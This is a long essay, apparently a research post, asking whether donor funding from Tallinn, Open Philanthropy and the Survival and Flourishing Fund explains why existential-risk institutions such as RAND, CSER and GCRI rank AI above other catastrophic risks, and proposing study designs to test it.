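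Other critics focused on RAND's ties to people who fear disaster from AI. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* cited a Politico report that RAND was increasingly entwined with a movement promoting fears of AI doom. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), an unnamed former defence official accused Matheny of deliberately placing in government people who shared his fears. The article quotes a 2017 talk in which Matheny urged effective altruists to take government jobs because even junior officials could have great influence. The talk is good evidence of Matheny's aims at the time, but the gifts to RAND can't explain it because they came six years later.

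### RAND's reply

A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the executive order, and that RAND's researchers had given technical help when policymakers asked for it. The spokesperson added that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. RAND also says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, regardless of who funds it.

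Matheny had explained the principle behind this to Schneider in 2023, saying that sponsors "own the question" and RAND owns the results. RAND's researchers often tell a sponsor that it is asking the wrong question, and they change the sponsor's mind perhaps a third of the time.

Anyone who uses this to answer the charge that donors buy conclusions still largely concedes that donors can influence which topics researchers study. If a sponsor pays for work on AI, AI's share of the institution's work goes up even when the researchers are completely honest about what they find.

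RAND's output fits this distinction. The five speakers at its March 2024 panel on whether AI was an existential risk disagreed about the main dangers (*Is AI an Existential Risk?*, 2024). A RAND scientist later described in Scientific American how a team that doubted whether forecasts of human extinction were useful to policymakers tried to work out how AI could cause it. Neither looks intended to please a donor. But both count towards RAND's AI share, and both are about extinction, a rare topic in Washington before people from the lineage began to raise it.

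### How far each explanation fits

| Institution | Redirection by money | Selection by the donor | Common response to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Strong evidence for extreme pandemics, none for AI | Strong | Best explanation for any AI work after 2022 |
| NTI | Some evidence for extreme biological risks, none for AI | Strong, with confidence in Cameron | Best explanation for any AI work after 2022 |
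| RAND | Likely for the amount of AI work | Strong, with confidence in Matheny | Strong, but of unknown size |

Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative show that Open Philanthropy grants can shift an institution's priorities without shifting them towards AI. Dropping the two from a comparison because of their high exposure to Open Philanthropy would treat money for pandemic work as if it were money for AI work. They still don't belong in the outside group for the simple test, because they specialize in particular threats.

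At RAND, the gifts probably paid for more AI work than government clients would have bought, and sooner. Some of that work would have happened anyway because of Matheny's own views and the release of ChatGPT. If Matheny left and the gifts continued, or if he stayed and the gifts stopped, RAND's publications over the next few years could better separate his influence from that of the gifts.

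## Whether reliance on donors changes what researchers study and say

Matheny's rule at RAND, that sponsors own the question and researchers own the results, applies to donors who ask for something. Donors can also influence research without asking, if researchers drop a topic or soften a criticism because they think they would otherwise lose a grant. This self-censorship does not show up in an institute's accounts. The best-known complaint about it in existential-risk research came from two members of the field in December 2021.

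### "Democratising Risk"

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field's methods were not yet adequate and might even increase the danger. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER, so both were criticizing colleagues.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, which in some situations favours whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. In the revised version of their paper (2024), they call this the field's original and by far most influential approach.

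The approach shapes the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition covers anything that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. His fuller typology also includes a failure to reach technological maturity, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would go in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which futures are good.

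This definition could affect AI's rank. If machines permanently took control of the future, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived, whereas a war that killed billions would not count if the survivors recovered.

The paper also describes a socially narrow field. Its main centres cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and its rich donors often hold advisory positions. The survey evidence is weaker because neither survey was of existential-risk researchers. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and in another survey 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be right, but think it dangerous for a whole field to rely on one.

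### What the senior scholars feared

When the paper came out, Cremer described how hard it had been to publish. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and the authors had chosen about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. She said that many effective altruists gave generous and useful comments, but others tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending important donors.

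Some of these people were senior scholars. They told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticizing the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy. The two also lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including disputes about whether donors would stop funding their institutions.

Cremer acknowledged that the authors didn't know whether these fears were warranted. Their account is evidence of what some people feared, but it comes from one side, names nobody, and provides little evidence of how donors would have behaved.

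Fear of losing a grant can keep researchers from publishing criticism even if the fear is mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher values publishing a criticism at $20,000 and could lose a $200,000 grant over it. If the true chance of losing the grant is 2%, the expected cost is $4,000, so publishing is worthwhile. But if the researcher believes the chance is 15%, the expected cost seems to be $30,000, and the researcher doesn't publish, even though the donor has punished nobody and might have liked the paper.

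When researchers withhold objections, their agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose that if the case for putting AI first had a certain serious flaw, there would be an 80% chance that somebody at a funded institute would notice it. If that person always spoke up, the chance of hearing no objection would be 20% with the flaw and 100% without it, so hearing none would favour the case by 5 to 1. If that person kept quiet half the time, the chance of hearing no objection despite the flaw would rise to 60%, and the ratio would fall to 5 to 3.

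Critics outside these institutes face less of this pressure, and many have publicly attacked the case for prioritizing AI risk, so self-censorship matters most for objections that only insiders know enough to make.

### The replies, and what happened to the money

MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry the authors had worried about funding. He offered to pay for in-depth criticism of effective altruism, longtermism or the practical conclusions people draw from them, and promised to consider suggestions by the end of January. Another person who recommends grants said a well-argued attack on orthodoxy would count strongly in an applicant's favour.

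These offers are evidence against the senior scholars' fears. But funders still decide which criticism is well argued, and Cremer had complained that reviewers demanded far more proof for the paper's claims than for ideas already popular in the field. Critics who take the money also come to depend on the people they criticize.

Other responses disputed the argument itself. Some reviewers told the authors that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist or didn't dominate the field. One commenter saw nothing wrong with a single ethical community having great influence over existential-risk research, because everyone gains when different communities specialize in different problems. Such specialization may well explain why the field is narrow, but it doesn't make the field's agreement about AI more independent, since people who joined because they shared an outlook were likely to agree anyway.

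Later funding records show no clear sign that donors retaliated against either author's institution. SFF lists no grant to CSER itself after 2021, but FLI gave it a large one in 2023, and Open Philanthropy had no direct grant to CSER that it could withdraw. FHI had relied much more heavily on Open Philanthropy, but it closed in 2024, so its later income can't show whether donors retaliated.

No donor is known to have cut off Cremer or Kemp because of the paper. Lists of grants would rarely reveal such a case, because they leave out rejected applications and those that researchers decided not to write. A fair test would compare how donors treated proposals of similar quality from known critics and from other researchers, but only the donors have the records.

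### Good Ventures withdraws from some subjects

In June 2024 Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would stop funding several subjects and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. The subjects it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. The foundation said it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

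The decision also closed off a subject that staff had wanted to explore. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave the example of digital minds research, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

Good Ventures said it had been working on more subjects than its leaders could handle. Moskovitz added that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money. He thought that work on digital minds encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He also thought AI safety deserved more of his limited attention at that time.

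Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the exits, so the clearest information comes from grantees. Several described their experiences in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum discussion from November 2024.

| Grantee | Support at stake | Position in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About $2 million a year, half its budget | New donor for the second half of 2026, and large cuts planned |
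| New York University's wild animal programme | Grant ending in August 2025 | New donor for a further year and a half |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% of its funding | New donor for 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals | Insect work covered through 2026, other projects insecure |
| Arthropoda Foundation | Grants to scientists who study insect sentience | Part of the money replaced |

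The new donor in most of these cases was the Navigation Fund. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* describes the fund's promise as non-binding and lasting only through 2026. The fund's money comes from McCaleb, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had supported GCRI through SFF.

Wild Animal Initiative shows the effect on research most clearly. It studies how to improve the lives of wild animals and gives university scientists grants to do the same. According to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*, it planned to cut those grants from $2 million to $670,000 because it wasn't sure it could sustain them without Open Philanthropy. Donations from its other supporters had also fallen in 2023, from $1.7 million to $1.3 million, so Open Philanthropy's exit may not explain the entire cut.

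This is better evidence of a donor's influence than most grant records provide. When a donor drops an institute after losing faith in its work, the institute's decline could be due to the work or to the lost money. Here the donor said the quality of the work was not the reason, and the institute still believed in its subject, but it planned to pay for only about a third as much outside research as before.

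Other funders supported research on digital minds. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* describes a consortium that Longview Philanthropy organized with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Longview's *Request for Proposals* covers a further round, which closed in July 2026. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had become willing to support its recommendations on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

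Work on the subject therefore continued after the loss of its largest potential donor, but some of the money came from McCaleb and Longview, two donors with ties to SFF.

### Whether the withdrawal says anything about AI's rank

The exits show that a donor's preferences can override the judgement of its own expert staff, but not that donors are the reason AI ranks above pandemics or nuclear war. Good Ventures didn't leave any programme entirely, its budget for farm animals stayed the same, and some of the subjects it dropped or declined to enter were about AI.

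Good Ventures' funding decisions even went against one of the founders' own institutions, LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, said that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's belief that most of Open Philanthropy's staff on AI safety and existential risk still thought LessWrong well worth funding, though Lightcone had an obvious interest in saying so.

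The separation had begun earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) describes grants of $2.96 million, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. If Moskovitz's money simply passed on the founders' priorities, it would be surprising to cut funding for the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, told Moskovitz that the new limits were discouraging people from working on unusual ideas. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's knowledge of how people felt and accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he said he hadn't intended. This comes closest to a donor confirming self-censorship, although Moskovitz was relying on a critic who had lost funding.

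Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided anything associated with the political right. Another participant flatly denied it, and others pointed to its past grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal-justice project at the American Conservative Union. The participants never clearly settled the dispute, and researchers who couldn't tell what Open Philanthropy would accept had a reason to avoid anything it might object to.

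### Donor intent at the Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences and its online forum. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that most of its money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with risks from new technologies. Robinson saw "some constraints based on donor intent" and would have felt it wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. To get more money, CEA also had to do well on the measures its funders cared about.

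A third of the main-stage content at CEA's 2023 conferences covered several causes at once. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals, so about 43% of all main-stage content was about existential risk alone (0.67 × 0.64). In 2024 CEA held a conference in the Bay Area on global catastrophic risks and gave the funder's priorities as one of its three reasons.

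Besides money, Robinson also gave as reasons that CEA's staff and the experts it consulted both tended to favour existential risk. These opinions may still depend on the funding. A reader replied that the projects CEA can get money for affect who wants to work there, and that the staff's views then affect which experts they trust. Robinson recognized a similar loop among the experts. If a survey of a leaders' meeting favours existential risk, the organizers may invite more specialists in it to the next meeting, and the next survey will favour it even more.

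Either side could cite Robinson's own career. He once thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged technology workers, but began to take it seriously after joining Open Philanthropy and talking at length with people who shared his values. A critic would say he absorbed his employer's outlook, while Robinson says that argument gradually changed his mind. It isn't possible to determine from a grant record which explanation is right.

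CEA's case is still more relevant to AI than the Good Ventures exits, because Robinson acknowledged that AI safety got more attention than any other cause and that funding was one reason. But the case concerns conferences and courses, while most of the institutions in the simple test do research.

### Measured effects in other fields

Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to change what scientists study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which lets most applicants choose their topics but also holds competitions on topics it chooses. Myers looked at how closely scientists' earlier work matched each competition and how the money on offer affected whether they applied. Myers found that it took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly.

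It probably takes less money to move existential-risk researchers at think tanks to a new topic than to move Myers's biomedical scientists. A biomedical scientist who changes topics may have to give up a laboratory and years of specialized training, whereas a policy researcher can quickly start reading about a new risk. Many think-tank researchers also lack a permanent university post. GCRI's staff took up AI projects with earmarked gifts and later returned to other subjects. If existential-risk researchers were as reluctant to move as Myers's scientists, AI grants would mostly attract people who already worked on something similar, and funders would be selecting researchers more than redirecting them.

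Myers's result is also consistent with donors changing a field without changing anybody's mind. They can pay for new posts and fill them with people who already want to study AI. The share of the field working on AI then rises even though no existing researcher has switched topics.

Research on corporate sponsorship gives more reason for concern. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies from several fields. In 19, researchers compared the topics of work with different sponsors and found that companies tended to favour products and activities they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed plans to steer whole fields towards topics that would help the companies in law and policy. In the other ten, which used surveys and interviews, researchers generally knew that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

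The 19 comparisons have the same weakness as a comparison of AI shares at a single date, because companies may pick scientists who already study their products. The internal documents are stronger evidence, since they record what the sponsors intended. Open Philanthropy's published plan to move the Johns Hopkins centre towards extreme pandemics is somewhat similar evidence, although Open Philanthropy was open about its aims and had nothing to sell.

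A company that funds research on its own products also has a clearer financial motive than a donor who fears extinction. Donors who own stock in AI companies are the most similar to such a company. The review is therefore good evidence that sponsors can shape research agendas, but it can't be used to estimate how much Tallinn's or Moskovitz's money has raised the share of any institute's work that is about AI.

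### Money and attention within AI safety

A genealogy of AI safety posted on LessWrong in July 2026 is an attempt to trace money and research across the whole field. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and uses keyword searches of research papers to measure attention to 23 subjects. It concludes that money and attention usually come at different times, often years apart, and that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

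The second conclusion depends on a very incomplete table. The individual grants total $764 million, with about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments, so philanthropists gave more over the whole period. Governments lead only in recent years. Their programmes could account for up to 59% of the roughly $577 million listed since 2022.

Many of the government figures are announced budgets, some spread over four or five years, while most of the philanthropic figures are grants. The table also has only 79 grant entries, while Open Philanthropy alone made more than 200 public grants for AI safety in 2025. By one estimate, those grants were worth more than all the government money in the table. Government funding has clearly grown, but the table doesn't show that it has overtaken philanthropy.

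The finding on attention has similar problems. The genealogy's most striking example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It received about $1 million in listed grants and had 37 times the field's average number of papers per grant dollar.

However, the $1 million leaves out the salaries of researchers at AI companies, who do much of this work, and the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Adding the investment would raise the total about 49-fold. At the same average rate, the number of papers would be about three-quarters of the number expected from the funding, and the huge surplus of attention would disappear.

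The order of events is more useful than the ratios. AI control research aims to keep AI systems safe even if they have harmful goals. Grants for it began in 2021, before papers on it became common, which is consistent with donors helping to start the subject. Papers on interpretability multiplied with few listed grants, so scientists and companies can also build a subject without much philanthropy. Neither pattern proves a cause, since donors may fund a subject because they expect it to grow.

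The genealogy can't show whether funding led institutions to prioritize AI over other risks, because it covers only AI safety, not pandemics or nuclear war. It also records which donor supported which subject, but has no separate field for the institution that received the grant. To check whether grants came before or after a change in priorities, an analyst would have to add the recipients and their work on other risks.

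## What a comparison of the cases can and cannot show

The simple test could include eleven institutions from the earlier cases. In this table, "none known" means the public records show no tie, though one may still exist.

| Institution | Founders | Share of income from the three funders | Earmarked money | Governance and staff ties | First known lineage money | AI's place now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
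| CSER | Price, Tallinn, Rees | Unknown; 45% of known grants since 2019 | One grant paid for the director's post | Tallinn on advisory board; first manager from FHI | 2012 | One of several risks |
| Leverhulme centre | Price, with CSER's manager | About 5% of known grants at most | All for AI | Bostrom led the Oxford branch | 2024 | Its only subject |
| GCRI | Baum, Barrett | About 35% in 2019–2022 | None from the three funders; half its budget from Irlam, for AI | Baum advised CSER | 2019 | 2 of 5 publications in 2024 |
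| Bulletin | Atomic bomb scientists | About 8% at most in 2020; unknown since 2022 | One grant, for articles on AI developers | Tallinn on Board of Sponsors | 2025 | One of four subjects |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Szombatfalvy | None known | None known | FHI authors in 2015 and 2016 | None known | Military uses only |
| Stockholm Resilience Centre | Environmental researchers | None known | None known | Paper shared with GCRI | None known | Effects on the environment |
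| Cascade Institute | Academics | None known | None known | None known | None known | One influence on linked crises |
| World Economic Forum | Klaus Schwab | None known | None known | Advice from Ord | None known | 5th of 33 risks over ten years |
| RAND | US Army Air Forces | Under 5% in 2023; unknown for its technology centre | Some for the technology centre | Matheny's ties to FHI | 2023, after small early grants | One large programme among many |
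| Johns Hopkins centre | Public health experts | About two-thirds in 2017–2019 | Some for extreme pandemics, none for AI | Advice from Open Philanthropy | 2017 | Part of biosecurity; share unknown |
| NTI | Nunn, Turner | Unknown | Biosecurity, none for AI | Yassif, from Open Philanthropy | 2017 | Part of biosecurity; share unknown |

The income shares are the weakest part of the table. The Leverhulme centre's 5% counts two grants in full, $280,000 from Tallinn and $517,693 from Open Philanthropy, though the centre may have had to share them. The rest of its known money is a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, which *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) puts at just over $15 million. The same announcement names Bostrom as head of the Oxford branch, which is a closer tie than a partnership between institutes.

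GCRI's share depends on how an analyst classifies Gordon Irlam. He isn't one of the three funders, so the figure of about 35% leaves out his gifts. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* thanks him as one of about 50 people who each gave roughly $5,000 or more. If a gift to MIRI makes someone a lineage donor, GCRI's share rises to about 85%. The thanks came years after Irlam began supporting GCRI, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in 2018.

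### How the result depends on the definition

An analyst who cares only about founders will put nine of the eleven in the outside group, leaving out CSER and the Leverhulme centre.

An analyst who considers only money has to set a limit on funding ties. If the limit is 10% of the whole institution's income, six institutions pass: the Leverhulme centre, the Global Challenges Foundation, the Stockholm centre, the Cascade Institute, the World Economic Forum and RAND. The Bulletin and NTI might also pass, but their accounts don't disclose enough to tell.

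If a known tie on any of the five dimensions disqualifies an institution, only the Cascade Institute remains. The effective numbers below come from the earlier formula for linked institutions.

| Definition | Outside institutions | Regularly assess several global risks | Effective number, correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 9 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
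| Money only, unclear cases left out | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Money only, unclear cases included | 8 | 3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| All five dimensions | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The results favor the critics most under the founders-only definition. None of the nine institutions clearly puts AI first, including the four that regularly assess several global risks: GCRI, the Bulletin, the Global Challenges Foundation and the World Economic Forum. At these correlations, those four provide as much evidence as 1.6 to 3.1 independent institutions would. Some also rank risks over shorter periods than FHI did, or count harms far less severe than extinction.

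Sorting by money weakens the critics' result for a bad reason. GCRI leaves the outside group and the Leverhulme centre joins it with an AI share of 100%. If the other five averaged 10%, which is an invented figure, the group's average would be

(5 × 10 + 100)/6 = 25%

The outsiders would seem 15 points keener on AI because the group now included a centre that CSER's own people had proposed.

The strictest definition gives no result. Only the Cascade Institute meets it, and the institute doesn't rank risks, so it can't show whether outsiders would put AI first. Ignoring the Stockholm centre's shared paper would let the centre qualify too, but it doesn't rank risks either.

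At a correlation of 0.5, nine institutions provide hardly more evidence than six. But the correlation should also change with the definition. Three of the nine institutions with outside founders have received large sums from Open Philanthropy. If ties like these gave the nine a correlation of 0.5, while the six with little lineage money had a correlation of 0.1, the six would provide more than twice as much evidence, equivalent to 4.0 independent institutions rather than 1.8.

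Outsiders are also linked to each other. Johan Rockström, who used to run the Stockholm Resilience Centre, helped write the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025). The two bodies' limited interest in AI may therefore come partly from the same circle of environmental scientists, just as two lineage institutes may both have got their interest in AI from Bostrom.

### Why statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem

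The usual way to separate the effects of founders and money is regression, which estimates each while holding the other fixed. This requires institutions with every combination of founder ties and funding. Here, most lineage institutions have lineage money, and most outsiders without it do little work on AI.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI's share averages 20% at outsiders without lineage money and 80% at lineage institutions with it. Founders, money, or any mixture of the two could explain the 60-point difference equally well. Only an outsider with lineage money or a lineage institution without it can separate the two effects, and the answer depends on which institution the analyst uses.

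The Leverhulme centre has lineage founders, very little lineage money and an AI share of 100%. The outsiders' share is 20%, so the comparison implies that founders add 80 points. But lineage institutions with lineage money average only 80%, so the money would have to lower the share by 20 points.

GCRI has outside founders and a good deal of lineage money, and two of its five publications in 2024 (40%) were about AI. That share implies that money adds 20 percentage points and founders add 40.

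A regression on all the data would combine these answers and produce a margin of error. That margin would rest on the assumption that the two institutions are typical of the combinations they represent. Neither is typical, because the Leverhulme centre had promised its funder to study AI, and much of GCRI's recent AI work came from a donor outside the three.

Adding more institutions would help only if they filled the gaps in the comparison, and donors tend to fund the most useful candidates first. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank founded in 1962, would have been a natural comparison for RAND, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $291,000 from Tallinn for the center's AI governance project in the first half of 2023. In 2024 Tallinn gave $326,000 to an AI governance laboratory at Brown University and $75,000 to FAccT, a leading conference for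 researchers in AI ethics. A donor who wants good work on AI has good reason to fund institutions outside the usual group, but each such grant leaves one fewer outside institution that works on AI and has no lineage money.

Dropping every institution that has no close match in the other group would leave almost none of these eleven to compare.

### Four better designs

All four designs start from a change in funding, so they measure the effect of money better than the effect of founders. They could still narrow the question, because money is one of the main ways the founders' influence might have spread.

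An analyst could follow each institution's AI share for several years before and after its first lineage grant. The dates in the first table help because they are spread out. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't explain a change at NTI in 2018, and institutions with later first grants can serve as comparisons for those with earlier ones. The Bulletin, for example, has no known grant from the three funders before July 2025.

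This design needs yearly publication lists, staff records and institutions' application dates. Its main weakness is that donors choose when to give. If they give just as an institute is about to expand its AI work, the grant will seem to have caused the expansion. There may also have been grants before the first known one. Tallinn's seed money for CSER, for example, came seven years before the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list begins.

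When one institution receives both earmarked and general money, the founders, the director and most of the staff are the same for both, so they can't explain any difference in what each paid for. GCRI is the best candidate for this comparison, because Irlam's gifts were earmarked for AI and Tallinn's could be used for any work.

The analyst would need to know which grant paid for each person's time and each paper. GCRI's old yearly accounts might contain some of this information. The main weakness is that managers can move money within a budget.

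A grant's label can mislead too, as with Tallinn's general support for AI: Futures and Responsibility, the Cambridge programme that works only on AI.

**Abrupt donor exits.** If an institute's AI share falls when a donor leaves, the money was probably holding it up. If the institute keeps working on AI with a smaller budget, its staff probably believed in the work. Exits can also show what happens to research on other risks. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people after catastrophes such as a nuclear war. Tallinn's listed grants to ALLFED fell by 97% in two years:

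| Year | Tallinn's listed grants to ALLFED |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,159,000 |
| 2024 | $113,000 |
| 2025 | $30,000 |

An analyst could check whether ALLFED then cut its food research, found other donors or took up AI. In 2026 Tallinn offered $19,000 plus up to $92,000 in matching money, but Moskovitz gave $562,000, so a linked donor replaced much of what ALLFED had lost.

The design needs budgets, staff lists and publications from before and after the donor's exit, including those of institutes that closed. Its main weakness is that the donor may have left because it lost faith in the work. The Good Ventures exits largely avoided this problem, but different evaluators may simply have thought less of ALLFED in 2024.

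An exit date set long in advance also avoids this problem. The end of the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant, for example, does not reflect how well the centre did. If the centre then turns to lineage donors, an analyst could see whether more of its papers deal with extreme risks.

**Applicants near a cut-off.** Suppose a donor scores applicants and funds everyone above 70. An institute that scores 71 should be much like one that scores 69, except that it gets a grant. If the winners' AI shares rise afterwards and the near-losers' don't, the grant is the likely cause. This comparison comes closest to an experiment, because small accidents of judgement determine which of these institutes get grants.

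The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes too little for anyone to try the test. Its 2025 announcement gives the amounts that each group of evaluators recommended for successful applicants, but it doesn't name the applicants who got nothing or include the curves the evaluators drew for each application.

Even with those data, the S-process would be awkward to use because it allocates money in small increments, so an applicant who just clears the funding line gets very little. In 2026, for example, a group at Vanderbilt University working on formal epistemology and AI safety got $5,000. A grant that small is unlikely to change anyone's priorities, so comparing applicants just above and just below the line would probably find no effect even if large grants had a big one.

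An analyst could look for a bend at the funding line instead of a jump. A better score brings more money only above the line, so if money draws institutes towards AI, the later change in their AI share should rise more steeply with the score above the line than below it. But detecting a bend takes far more applicants than detecting a jump, and few outside institutes that study several risks apply.

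The first stage of the process removes some applicants before anyone scores them fully. According to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, a small early payment that guarantees a place in the round. Applicants that never got one would be mostly missing from the scores, so the fund would have to release its early decisions as well as the scores.

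Differences between evaluators might be more useful. Of the $1.022 million recommended for RAND's technology centre in 2025, $749,000 came from the Freedom Track and $274,000 from the Main Track. Applicants don't choose who judges them, so some win large grants because one enthusiast happened to take part that year. Researchers could compare institutes that drew generous evaluators with similar ones that drew strict evaluators if the fund gave them every evaluator's scores, with names removed. The result would still apply mainly to institutes that asked Tallinn for money.

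### Settling the rules in advance

All of these designs require judgement calls, and people who already know which institutes favour AI will be tempted to make the calls that suit them. These cases alone involve five choices: whether Irlam counts as a lineage donor, whether missing data count as independence, whether to measure RAND or only its technology centre, where to put CSER, and whether a paper on AI and viruses is about AI. With two options for each, there are 32 versions of the comparison, and someone could try them all and publish the one they liked best.

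An analyst should therefore publish the rules before collecting figures on priorities. One person could then code the founders, money and other ties without seeing the publications, while another coded the publications without knowing who funded them. A third could check a sample of both. For choices with no clear answer, such as how to classify CSER, the analyst should commit to reporting the results for every option.

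The rules for classifying publications need as much care as those for classifying funding. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave its 2025 prize for new writers to Ethan Beaty for an article about AI misinformation in emergencies, which included the example of a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. A coder could count the article as AI, as nuclear risk or as half of each. The article also appeared two months after the Future of Life Institute published its grant for articles on AI developers, and a coder who knew about the grant might be quicker to classify it as AI.

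Coders also shouldn't treat the order of a list as a ranking. In July 2026 Baum described a career spent studying "climate change, nuclear war, runaway AI, etc." The list shows that Baum takes all three seriously, but not that Baum ranks AI third.

It is too late to do this properly for the years covered here, because anyone who knows the field already knows roughly what these institutions published. The rules would be better applied to future work. An analyst could publish them now and use them on what each institution produces in 2027 and 2028.

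### Whether any of this bears on the danger from AI

A defender of AI's priority could accept everything said about money and still think the comparison misses the point. Whether people could lose control of a powerful AI system depends on how such systems work, not on who the donors are, so anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should study the systems and the arguments about them. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Even if Tallinn had paid for all the papers on AI risk, their arguments would be no better or worse.

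A funding tie doesn't prove that the danger from AI is imaginary. A founder effect, if someone found one, also wouldn't show that AI deserves a lower rank, because the founders could have had a lasting influence beyond what their arguments deserved at the time and still have picked the right risk.

Most people who hear that AI is the greatest threat can't check the case for themselves. Legislators, journalists and students rely partly on agreement among many institutions, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the institutions came to agree. Suppose nine institutions put AI first, and each one's opinion on its own would favour the claim by 2 to 1. If they judged independently, their combined support would be 512 to 1 (2⁹). If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only about 1.8 independent institutions, and the support would fall to roughly 3.5 to 1 (2^1.8).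 This way of combining opinions is only approximate, but the drop in support is large.

The nine opinions still favour the claim in the second case. Shared donors can weaken the support that agreement provides, possibly to nothing, but they don't turn it into evidence that AI is safe. A critic who points out that the Bulletin, the Global Challenges Foundation and the World Economic Forum don't put AI first is also relying on agreement, which is weakened in the same way because those organisations read the same news and often consult the same kinds of expert.

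People who can judge the arguments directly rely less on whether others agree, but they still depend on donors for some of what they read. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, for example, hardly any money went to catastrophic risks other than AI and biological threats. Comparing the best case for worrying about AI with the best case for worrying about giant volcanic eruptions therefore means comparing the work of a well-funded field with that of a few specialists. The case for worrying about AI may be stronger because the danger is greater, or partly because more people have had time to make it.
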